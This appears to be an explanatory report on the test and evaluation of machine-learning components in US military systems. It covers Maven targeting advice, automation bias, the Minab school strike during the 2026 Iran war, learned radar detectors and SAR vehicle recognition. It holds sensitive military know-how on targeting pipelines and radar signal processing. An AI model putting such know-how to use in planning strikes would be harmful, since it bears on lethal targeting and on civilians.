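Testers don't fire an artillery piece at every possible range. If they fire it at 10 and 20 kilometres, they can estimate what it will do at 15, because they know from physics that the results change smoothly in between. They also know where to expect trouble, such as when the shell is near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense, comprehensive testing of a complex system depends on this ability to estimate performance between and beyond test points. Its February 2025 guidebook concludes that such testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and gives five reasons.

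One difficulty is that a learned component's outputs are unpredictable in practice. Its errors may follow no known statistical distribution, and they need not grow gradually as conditions get worse. Failures may be scattered throughout its operating range rather than concentrated at the edges. Aircraft testers know to look for problems near the speed of sound, but for most learned components no theory predicts where the failures will be.

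Another problem is sensitivity to small changes in the input. The boat's classifier might recognise a trawler from 30 and 40 degrees off its bow, yet miss it at 35. This sensitivity can also make failures hard to reproduce. If testers go back the next day, the light and waves will have changed, so the camera will produce a different grid of numbers and the failure may not recur.

DoD's third reason is that some models are complex and opaque. Testers who understand how a component reaches its answers can work out what it would do in conditions they haven't tried. Porter and colleagues argue that testers can't do this with a "black box", a component whose workings they can't follow. DoD gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stops at every stop sign in its tests because it reacts to a certain shade of red. It will also stop for other red objects. Porter and colleagues also found that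 contractors' proprietary claims had already turned several otherwise understandable systems into black boxes for testers.

DoD also points to the high dimensionality of "parameter spaces". It uses "parameter" for both the adjustable numbers inside a model and the conditions in which a system operates. There are too many of either to explore completely, and no simple rule connects them, so testers can't look at a few million numbers inside a model and infer that the boat will work in fog.

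The last of the five reasons is that a system's behaviour depends in complicated ways on its training data. Two teams could use the same code and design but produce classifiers with different weaknesses, because one team photographed its ships in summer and the other did not. Reviewing the code would not reveal the difference, so testers also need the data, which suppliers may refuse to share.

These problems affect design of experiments, the statistical method that DoD testers commonly use to get the most information from a small number of trials. The method relies on estimating performance between the conditions tested. DoD warns that, with learned components, it tends to make behaviour look more predictable than it is and to miss the worst cases. It may still measure average performance well. To find the worst cases, testers need a different kind of test, in which they use each result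 to decide where to look next for a failure. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, testers can't tell from that alone whether the system is sound or they looked in the wrong places.

### Does anything else get tested completely?

One objection is that this standard would rule out nearly everything the armed forces use. Exhaustive testing is impractical for most ordinary software, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge, and DoD accepts that large hand-written programs can be almost impossible to analyse thoroughly. The record of conventional weapons is not very reassuring either, since a 2015 Institute for Defense Analyses assessment found that only about half of the systems under DoD oversight met their reliability requirements. Human operators are tested even less. A driving test takes less than an hour on the road and does not cover every combination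 of rain, cyclists and roadworks.

The objection is right that certainty is the wrong standard. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) bases the amount of testing on context, including urgency and risk, and expects users to compare a system's performance with AI to its performance before the AI was added. If tired crews collide with fishing vessels on one pass in 200, a boat that does so on one pass in 1,000 would be an improvement, even if nobody can explain all its mistakes.

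But testers still have to show that the boat is that good, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. They can accept a short test for a person because they already know a great deal about people. A driving examiner who sees a learner stop at a stop sign can safely assume that she would also stop at one with a sticker on it, but testers would have to check that a classifier still recognised the sign. Mistakes also vary from person to person, whereas a hundred boats with the same parameters share the same weakness and may all fail in the same conditions, such as fog.

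Human training offers a useful model for systems too dangerous to test fully. Porter and colleagues compare them to newly qualified doctors, who start with less risky work under supervision and take on riskier work as they show competence. That approach needs a supervisor who can step in, and some planned systems will give a supervisor little opportunity to do so.

### What makes some systems harder to assure

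Six properties seem likely to make these limits more serious:

- Less time to intervene. If a person has two seconds to notice and stop a mistake, testers have to judge the software largely on what it does alone.
- Irreversible effects. An analyst can correct a wrong label, but nobody can call back a missile after it hits. The tolerable failure rate is therefore lower, and the number of trials rises in proportion.
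- An adapting opponent. The enemy can seek out the conditions in which the system fails, so an average over typical conditions is a poor guide.
- Varied surroundings. More factors mean more combinations, and a greater chance that the important one never came up in testing.
- Long absence from human contact. Small errors have time to build up, and a demonstration has to last long enough to reveal them.
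- Scarce realistic data. Developers have less to train on, and testers have fewer trials that they can honestly describe as coming from the conditions of use.

This list is a way to organise the cases, not an established result, and the cases may not support it. Adding up the properties wouldn't give a meaningful score, partly because they overlap. For example, realistic data are scarce partly because opponents hide their equipment. A narrow task can also offset several of the properties. An underwater vehicle that spends a month alone mapping an empty stretch of seabed may need less evidence than an analyst's targeting tool, if the worst it can do is get lost.

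## How is machine learning used in surveillance and targeting advice?

Machine-learning software finds vehicles, ships and buildings in aerial images. Other software combines these detections with further intelligence, ranks the possible targets and suggests a weapon for each. US forces used this advice on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran. A person approves each strike, but approval prevents mistakes only if the reviewer has the time and information to notice them. There is little public evidence about how often reviewers have both.

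### From photograph to approved strike

Suppose a drone photographs an industrial district in which one of several thousand objects is a truck-mounted missile launcher. A trained network, called a detector, draws a box around each object of possible interest and scores each box between 0 and 1. Developers or users set a threshold, perhaps 0.6, and analysts see only the boxes that score higher. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more launchers but also flags more cranes and tankers. If each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide fills only about 400 pixels, which gives the detector little detail to work with.

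The software then classifies the object as a launcher, a crane or something else. Many networks detect and classify in a single pass, but mistakes in the two tasks have different consequences. If the software labels the launcher a crane, an analyst may still look at the box and correct the label, but if it misses the launcher entirely, there is no box to draw the analyst's attention to it.

The next step is fusion, in which software matches the object with other reports about the same place, such as an intercepted radio signal, last week's satellite image or an entry in a target database. The software can also make errors at this step. It may count a launcher that moves five kilometres between two photographs as two launchers, and a radio signal that sensors can locate only to within a kilometre could have come from any vehicle in that area.

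The system ranks possible targets by criteria such as military value and how soon each might move, then recommends an aircraft and a bomb. Neither step requires machine learning. Engineers can, for instance, write rules that match weapons to targets by range, availability and blast radius.

Finally, analysts, lawyers and commanders decide whether to strike. People late in this process often see less of the original evidence. The image analyst sees 400 pixels, while the commander may see a symbol on a map marked "launcher, 0.87". That number is an 87 per cent probability only if developers have calibrated the scores, by checking that about 87 of every 100 objects with that score are launchers. Even then, the calibration holds only for images like the ones they checked.

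### How Maven grew

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that Google, Project Maven's first technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the Maven Smart System, which searches drone video and also takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, radar and intercepted signals. Yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapon for each target.

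Maven is therefore partly a set of learned detectors and partly a shared map, database and office tool. When an official credits Maven with a strike, a network may have found the target in an image, or staff may only have used the platform to manage a target that people had chosen years earlier, and these two cases need very different evidence.

DoD awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024. It was to run for five years and bring Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations, according to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. In May 2025 DoD raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion. (The headline in Tom's Hardware gives $13 billion, but the article itself gives $1.3 billion.)

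In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it stable, long-term funding. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, adds that Feinberg moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to DoD's chief digital and AI office and put the Army in charge of future contracts.

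Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, a senior official told Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps has since made Maven available to all its commands, including the reserves, under a licence that began on 1 October. Not all these users choose targets, since the platform now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). DoD's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

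This growth shows that staff find Maven useful, but it is weak evidence that its detectors are accurate. The growth also makes earlier evidence less relevant, because a trial with experienced image analysts does little to show how well a reservist with a new account will judge the same yellow boxes.

### How accurate are the detectors?

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are old and cover only the identification of tanks. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, or less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures leave out how often the soldiers or the software mistook something else for a tank, which matters at least as much when the result may be a strike. Developers have also had more than two years to improve the models, so the figures don't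 show Maven's accuracy in the war with Iran.

Snow changes the background, hides edges and covers the colours a detector may depend on. A change of camera angle can reduce accuracy just as much. In December 2021 Defense One reported on an experimental Air Force program that engineers had trained to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. Testers then used it to look for several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence scores corresponded to a success rate of about 90 per cent, so an analyst who trusted the scores would not have known that it was performing poorly.

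Civilian researchers have measured this kind of distribution shift more carefully. In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on satellite images taken before 2013 to sort sites into 62 categories of building and land use, including educational institutions and military facilities. The network was right about 60 per cent of the time on other images from the same period, 53 per cent on images from 2016 onwards, and only 32 per cent on the later images of Africa.

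An average over all the test images would have hidden that weakness. Testers can find it by reporting results separately for each region, season, sensor and viewing angle, if they have enough labelled images for each. The next war may start in a country where US forces haven't recently operated, and that is where testers are least likely to have enough images.

### Why most alerts can be false

Rare targets lower a detector's precision, as they did for the ship classifier, and targets on land may be much rarer than warships at sea. Suppose 1 object in 1,000 is a target, and a detector finds 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Among 100,000 objects there are 100 targets, of which it finds 95. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 other objects. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts are correct:

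95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087, or about 9 per cent

Statisticians call the share of targets among all objects the base rate, and overlooking it is a common mistake. A supplier could truthfully advertise a detector that "finds 95 per cent of targets with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate", and a buyer might wrongly assume that most of its alerts are right. If 1 in 1,000 objects is a target, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 9,500 of the other objects for 90 per cent of its alerts to be correct.

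Fusion can greatly increase the probability that an alert is correct. Before the detector runs, the odds that a given object is a target are 1 to 999. The detector is 95 times as likely to flag a target as another object, so an alert changes the odds to 95 to 999. Suppose analysts also intercept a radio signal that is 20 times as likely to come from a target as from anything else. The odds become 1,900 to 999, a probability of about 66 per cent. A third source as strong as the radio signal would raise the probability to 97 per cent.

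This calculation works only if the sources' errors are independent. If an analyst labelled a building "barracks" in 2012 and three later reports copied the label, the four documents amount to one piece of evidence. Software that counts them as four will place too much confidence in the label.

A human reviewer is also an extra source, though an imperfect one. Suppose a reviewer approves all 95 real targets and rejects nine in ten of the false alerts. She will still approve 100 objects that are not targets, so just over half of her approvals will be wrong. For about 90 per cent of her approvals to be right, she would have to reject 99 per cent of the false alerts. That is hard because the objects she has to reject are the ones that looked most like targets to the software, and they may look like targets to her as well.

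The reviewer also can't correct what the software never shows her. A missed launcher is a lost opportunity, but if the software is supposed to mark schools and hospitals, missing one could be deadly, because she sees no blue outline and may assume that someone has checked the site.

### Do people check what the computer tells them?

When automation bias takes the form of too much trust, people overlook problems because the computer raised no alert, or do something wrong because the computer recommended it.

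*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer aid that warned them of problems and suggested what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always correct. When the aid failed to warn of a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

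Trained military crews who face real consequences may check more carefully than students in a laboratory. But the students could catch the computer's mistake by glancing at a reliable gauge, and targeting staff often lack an equally easy check.

An experiment closer to military work suggests that training helps, though the benefit may not increase steadily. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make some of them trust AI more without making them better at spotting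 its errors. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the results don't predict what military users will do, but they are a reason to test them.

The share of alerts that are false also affects how analysts respond. They may start to ignore all alerts if only 9 per cent are correct, and may stop checking them if 99 per cent are. A more accurate detector can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, and testers who measure only the detector will miss this effect.

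### What happened in the war with Iran?

US officials have said publicly that Maven played a large part in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. They say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Cameron Stanley, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. These are official claims about speed, and they don't include how many of the targets were what staff believed them to be or how many a learned component found.

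On the first day, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in March an earlier count of at least 168 dead, from UN and Iranian officials. The school stood on land that was once inside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 walls and entrances separated the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch.

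Unnamed officials involved in DoD's internal investigation gave Bloomberg most of the explanation for how this happened, in a report that the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said staff had entered the site into Maven with an old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility. At least one analyst had noticed changes there by 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The officials said some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. The officials could not explain why staff expected this.

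Palantir denies that it was responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. DoD says the investigation is still open and has not released the report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who say officials intend to wait until after the elections. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

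The public evidence does not show that AI chose the school or that an image classifier mistook it for a barracks. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that people kept the final authority over what to attack. According to the officials, the fatal mistake was an outdated database entry, which even a perfect launcher detector would not have corrected.

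Over-reliance on Maven could still have contributed. If staff believed that the software checked for outdated records, they had less reason to look at a recent image themselves. But they also had a very tight deadline, and nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the same people would have noticed the playground without Maven. A fair test would compare staff with and without the software, using the same records and deadline.

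After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. To judge the function, testers would also need to know how many bad records it misses. Staff now have more reason to expect Maven to find outdated information, so they could rely on it even more.

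### Language models and intelligence reports

Officials say Maven also helps targeting staff process about 6 million pages of text a day, though "process" could mean anything from indexing a page for search to summarising it. Reuters reported that Maven has used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. A language model is a network trained to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions, write summaries and draft plans.

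What Claude did during the war is less clear. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven was generating targets and ranking them by priority, but that leaves open whether a language model did the ranking or mainly summarised documents while other software handled the list. The difference matters because a poor summary may mislead one analyst, while a poor ranking affects which targets receive attention at all.

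Summaries are hard to check because a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a 40-page file on a military compound mentions only once, on page 31, that part of the compound now has a separate entrance and a playground. A summary might omit that line and get everything else right. An analyst can check a box that a model has drawn around a truck by looking at the image, but to find this omission she would have to read the whole file. That would take 80 minutes at two minutes a page, so the summary would save her no time.

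Testers can have experts list the facts in a set of files that a commander would need, then measure how many of those facts appear in the summaries. They can separately check whether the files support each statement in a summary. Even rare omissions matter greatly at this scale. If software that summarizes 6 million pages a day dropped an important warning from one page in 100,000, it would drop 60 warnings a day.

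In early 2026 DoD designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the safety limits on its model, Claude. If officials replace Claude with another company's model, testers will have to measure omissions again, as they would if Claude were retrained.

### When does human review catch mistakes?

Review works best when the reviewer can find the mistake with a quick, independent check. An analyst who has a sharp image, a few minutes and no stake in the answer can probably tell a crane from a launcher. If she has only the outdated record that misled the software, she may wrongly approve the target even after careful thought.

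Reviewing more targets an hour leaves less time for each decision. Bloomberg's 2024 report described a targeting officer who could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is an average of 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. At the faster rate, the 1,094 alerts in the earlier example would take nearly 14 hours to review. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. About 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to divide 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, they would have 72 seconds to judge each one.

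These figures don't prove that reviews in Iran were hasty. Staff prepare many targets long before a war, and several teams can work at once. Staff could also use the time saved to check targets more carefully. But investigators found that in the days before the attack on Iran, work on target lists that used to take hours was taking several minutes, and the administration wanted a very large first wave of strikes. In that situation, commanders are likely to use the extra speed to hit more targets.

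A second reviewer with different information may help more than a second look at the same screen. DoD's civilian-harm teams used to provide this kind of review, mapping the civilians around a site and suggesting safer ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials could not establish whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but a map of the area's schools would have been the kind of independent evidence that Maven's target record lacked.

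Reviewers also need to know what the software does not do. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that service members must understand a system's limits and recognise when handing it a decision would be inappropriate. The expectation that Maven would flag outdated records suggests that a general warning about AI is not enough. Training would have to cover specific limits, such as the software's failure to check when an analyst last confirmed a building's use.

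Testers can measure how well staff review catches mistakes by planting some in an exercise. They could add buses labelled as launchers and schools labelled as barracks to the queue, then count how many the staff approve at wartime speed. By the trial-counting formula, if staff approved none of 299 independent planted mistakes, testers could claim with 95 per cent confidence that staff approve fewer than 1 per cent of such errors. The result would apply only to the kinds of error that testers planted. It would also probably overstate how well staff catch errors, because people who know they are in an exercise tend to watch for tricks.

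## What does machine learning do in a radar?

A radar sends out radio waves, and software picks out the returning echoes that matter. Engineers can use machine learning to separate targets from clutter, tell drones from birds, recognise vehicles in radar images and choose the next signal to send. Networks score about 99 per cent on a standard public test of vehicle recognition, but this is weak evidence of how they would perform in combat. In a harder test, a network that was right 97 per cent of the time on familiar terrain was right only 23 per cent of the time on new terrain. It is unclear how much US radars use machine learning. The Pentagon's latest operational test report doesn't mention it in its entries on two new Army air-defence radars.

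### From echo to label

A pulse that returns after 200 microseconds has travelled 60 kilometres out and back, so the object is 30 kilometres away. If the object is approaching at speed v, the echo's frequency rises by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a truck approaching at 15 metres a second adds 1,000 hertz. The radar uses these measurements to sort the echoes into cells, each covering a small range of directions, distances and speeds.

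Detection software separates cells that contain an object from those that contain only noise or clutter (unwanted echoes from the ground, sea or rain). Tracking software then joins detections from successive scans into a path, and a classifier labels the path, for example as "helicopter". Finally, the radar selects where to look next and what kind of pulse to send.

Researchers have tried machine learning at most of these steps. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reviews more than 600 papers, including work on detection, image recognition and the design of waveforms (the shape and timing of the pulses). But radars did all these jobs for decades without machine learning, and for detection the older method has an advantage over learned software.

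### One false alarm in a million

The simplest detector reports a target whenever the power in a cell exceeds a threshold T. In ordinary noise with average power μ, an empty cell exceeds the threshold with probability e^(−T/μ). A threshold of 13.8μ therefore gives one false alarm per million empty cells. If rain then quadruples the background power, a rise of 6 decibels, the same threshold gives one false alarm per 32 empty cells.

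A constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detector adjusts to the rain. It averages the power in N neighbouring cells and sets the threshold at α times that average. For the same kind of noise, the probability of a false alarm is

P = (1 + α/N)^(−N)

The background power doesn't appear in this formula, so the false-alarm rate stays the same however hard it rains, if the rain affects all the cells equally. With 16 neighbours, engineers get one false alarm per million cells by setting α to about 22.

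A radar that divides its surroundings into 1,000 distances, 100 directions and 10 speeds has a million cells. If each cell has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the radar will average one false alarm per scan and have at least one on 63 per cent of scans. If a scan takes 10 seconds, it will average 8,640 false alarms a day.

Tracking removes most false alarms caused by noise. If the software starts a track only when a second detection appears among the nearest 100 cells on the next scan, noise will start a false track about once in 10,000 scans, or every 28 hours. This works because noise in one scan is independent of noise in the next. It may not remove false alarms from a wind turbine, which can appear in the same place on every scan.

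CFAR also works poorly where the background changes abruptly. Suppose a cell lies on rough land, but 8 of its 16 neighbours lie on a calm sea that returns almost no echo. The average is then too low, and the false-alarm rate in that cell rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. A learned detector might do better because it can use the whole pattern of echoes, including the line of the coast.

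The disadvantage is that no formula gives the learned detector's false-alarm rate, so testers have to measure it. If the detector raised no false alarms in about three million empty cells, the trial-counting formula would let testers be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million. The radar could collect that many cells in three scans, but they would all come from one coastline in one afternoon's weather. The test would therefore reveal very little about how the detector performs in other places or weather.

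*A Digital Engineering Approach to Testing Modern AI and Complex Systems* (Guerci, Gogineni and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of learned detectors on a simulated airborne radar that looked for moving vehicles near the coast of Southern California. According to a blog summary of the work, which the Air Force Research Laboratory cleared for release, the best of three networks had false-positive and false-negative rates of 0.00, though an error rate of one in 250 would also round to 0.00. When the team raised the clutter by 6 decibels, performance fell significantly, so the engineers enlarged the simulated antenna from 50 elements to 200. This was a useful result from a cheap test, but the team had to think of raising the clutter first, and real clutter may differ from the simulator's in ways that nobody thought to vary.

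### Drones and birds

A small drone and a large bird can fly at similar speeds and return similar amounts of energy, but their moving parts differ. If a drone's rotor blades are 12 centimetres long and turn 100 times a second, their tips move at about 75 metres a second. At a radar wavelength of 3 centimetres, the blades shift parts of the echo by up to 5,000 hertz above and below the frequency of the echo from the drone's body. A wing that flaps at 5 metres a second shifts it by only about 330 hertz, and the shift repeats more slowly.

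Engineers can write rules for clear cases, or train a classifier on recorded echoes to deal with weak and overlapping ones. The classifier may still have trouble with a gliding bird, or with a fixed-wing drone whose propeller is hidden behind its body. The base rate is also a problem. If 2,000 birds fly past in a day and the classifier mislabels 1 per cent of them as drones, the crew will get 20 false warnings.

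### Choosing the next pulse

No single waveform suits every target. A radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second can measure distances up to 150 kilometres before the echoes of one pulse overlap with the next. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, however, it can measure speeds towards or away from the radar unambiguously only up to 7.5 metres a second. At 10,000 pulses a second, the limits are 15 kilometres and 75 metres a second. Radars have long switched between waveforms by written rules. In a "cognitive" radar, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate tracks, could choose the waveform instead.

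Such a policy is harder to test than a classifier. Testers can run a new classifier on old images, but a radar recording contains only the echoes of the pulses that the radar sent. If a new policy would have sent a different pulse, the recording can't show what would have come back, so testers need a simulator or a live radar. In combat, an enemy can also affect the policy's choices, for example by jamming some frequencies.

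The early research relied on simulators. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a survey of machine learning for radio signals, lists four studies of cognitive radar, all of which used only synthetic data. The survey explains that this is a weakness because simulators may leave out some of the distortions that real signals pick up from imperfect transmitters and receivers and from reflections along the way.

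### How much of a vehicle's score comes from the vehicle?

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground by combining echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, but its images are harder to interpret than photographs. Metal corners can look bright from one direction and disappear from another, so a tank's appearance changes greatly with the viewing angle.

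Most research on automatic target recognition (ATR) in these images uses MSTAR, a public dataset of ten types of military vehicle that the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the late 1990s. In the standard test, developers train a network on 3,671 images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and test it on 3,203 taken from 15 degrees. Modern networks classify about 99 per cent of the test images correctly.

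*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) compares a network trained on the full MSTAR images with one trained on images with the vehicle blacked out. The second network's input was only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge of each image, yet it identified the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Researchers have known since 2004 that MSTAR's backgrounds can be used to identify the vehicles, but they don't know exactly why, because some details of how the data were collected aren't public.

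Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced it, had warned that success under MSTAR's ideal conditions doesn't show that the recognition problem is solved. The new dataset has the same weakness when the training and test images come from the same scenes. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that the networks named correctly.

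| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle and nearby ground only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Random guess | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the last column, the networks were trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested on vehicles near factories, in towns and in woodland. Accuracy was higher without the background than with it, so what the networks had learned about the background caused errors. But even when the images showed little except the vehicle, the network was wrong more than two-thirds of the time, so the background explains only part of the failure.

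Pretraining on radar images did not help. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, relied more heavily on MSTAR's backgrounds and scored 16.8 per cent on the new scenes. Shaya tried only one training method for it, so another might do better.

### Different angles and missing vehicles

*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder versions of the MSTAR test, which use steeper viewing angles of 30 and 45 degrees, or different versions of two armoured vehicles, the BMP2 and T72. Shaya measured the effect of angle on ATRNet-STAR, giving each network the same number of training images. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on other images taken at that angle. Across all the training sets, accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees away from the nearest training angle, 39 per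 cent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help.

Adding training images from a new angle for only some vehicles can make a network worse at recognising the others from that angle. In one experiment, a network trained on images taken from 15 degrees correctly identified 22 per cent of vehicles in images taken from 60 degrees. When Shaya added training images taken from 60 degrees for 30 of the 40 vehicles, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9 per cent. The network misidentified about 90 per cent of the images of those ten as one of the 30. It had apparently learned to associate the 60-degree angle itself with those 30 vehicles.

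This would be dangerous in a war, because developers are likely to have many images of some vehicles and very few of others. A user who tested the network on the 30 vehicles with many images would find it right 69 per cent of the time and might trust it on the other vehicles too. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment counted wrong identifications and did not report confidence scores.

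Shaya suggests a safeguard in which software compares the angle of each image, which the radar's operators know, with the angles in the training set for each vehicle, and sends the image to an analyst if the gap is too large. This doesn't rely on the network to detect when an image is unlike its training data, but it wouldn't catch a vehicle that is missing from the training set altogether.

### Can simulated images fill the gaps?

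Developers can't fly a radar around an enemy's newest launcher, but they can build a 3D model of it and calculate its echoes. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) did this for MSTAR's ten vehicles in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, using ordinary 3D models from the internet. They combined images from two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways, hoping that the errors of one would offset those of the other. Networks trained only on simulated images correctly identified the vehicle in almost 88 per cent of real images, compared with about 71 per cent in an earlier attempt.

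Some of the remaining error comes from the ground. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the surface beneath it, so the same tank looks different on rough and smooth soil. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) found that leaving this variation out of the training images can lower accuracy by more than 4 percentage points. They simulated 30 ground surfaces for each of 21,600 views, which took less than four hours on one graphics processor, and reached 87 per cent accuracy.

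These scores are lower than the usual 99 per cent but are probably better evidence that the networks recognise vehicles. The networks never saw MSTAR's real backgrounds during training, and the researchers varied the simulated ones at random, so the networks could not learn which patch of ground went with which vehicle. They still got about one answer in eight wrong, on a test with only ten possible answers and a viewing angle close to those in training. Most of the researchers work for Scalian, the French company that develops both simulators, so independent tests on new terrain would be useful.

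### Which US radars use it?

The Army's Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS) is a new radar for the Patriot air-defence system. Sentinel A4 is a smaller radar meant to detect, classify and track drones, cruise missiles, aircraft, rockets and mortar rounds. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has an entry on each radar, and neither entry mentions machine learning. The LTAMDS entry describes the radar as "dynamically adapting to the evolving threat environment", but a radar can adapt by following written rules. Neither radar is therefore a confirmed example of machine learning in service, but the entries don't rule it out, because they describe the performance of whole radars and seldom say how engineers wrote the software.

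Both radars also lack more basic evidence. DOT&E judged LTAMDS "not currently suitable" because prototypes were unreliable and took too long to set up and pack away. DOT&E could not assess the radar's effectiveness against tactical ballistic missiles, because the simulations for that part of the test lacked valid accreditation. The Army plans to send two specially configured radars to Guam in fiscal 2027 and to decide on full production in late fiscal 2028.

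Sentinel A4 began its main operational test in early 2025 without production-standard radars, a realistic network or the weapons it is meant to guide. The Army planned a second phase for early 2026 with only one production radar. If engineers add a learned classifier to either radar, testers will need many more realistic trials, and the Army is already struggling to provide enough to test the radar itself.

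### What went wrong with Patriot in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's software sorted tracks by criteria that people had written, not with a learned classifier. Patriot batteries still shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* adds that a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Patriot also appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. This matches the 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported and called unacceptable.

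The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and displayed it to the Patriot crew as one. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the track met all the classification criteria, and the crew followed the rules for self-defence when they fired.

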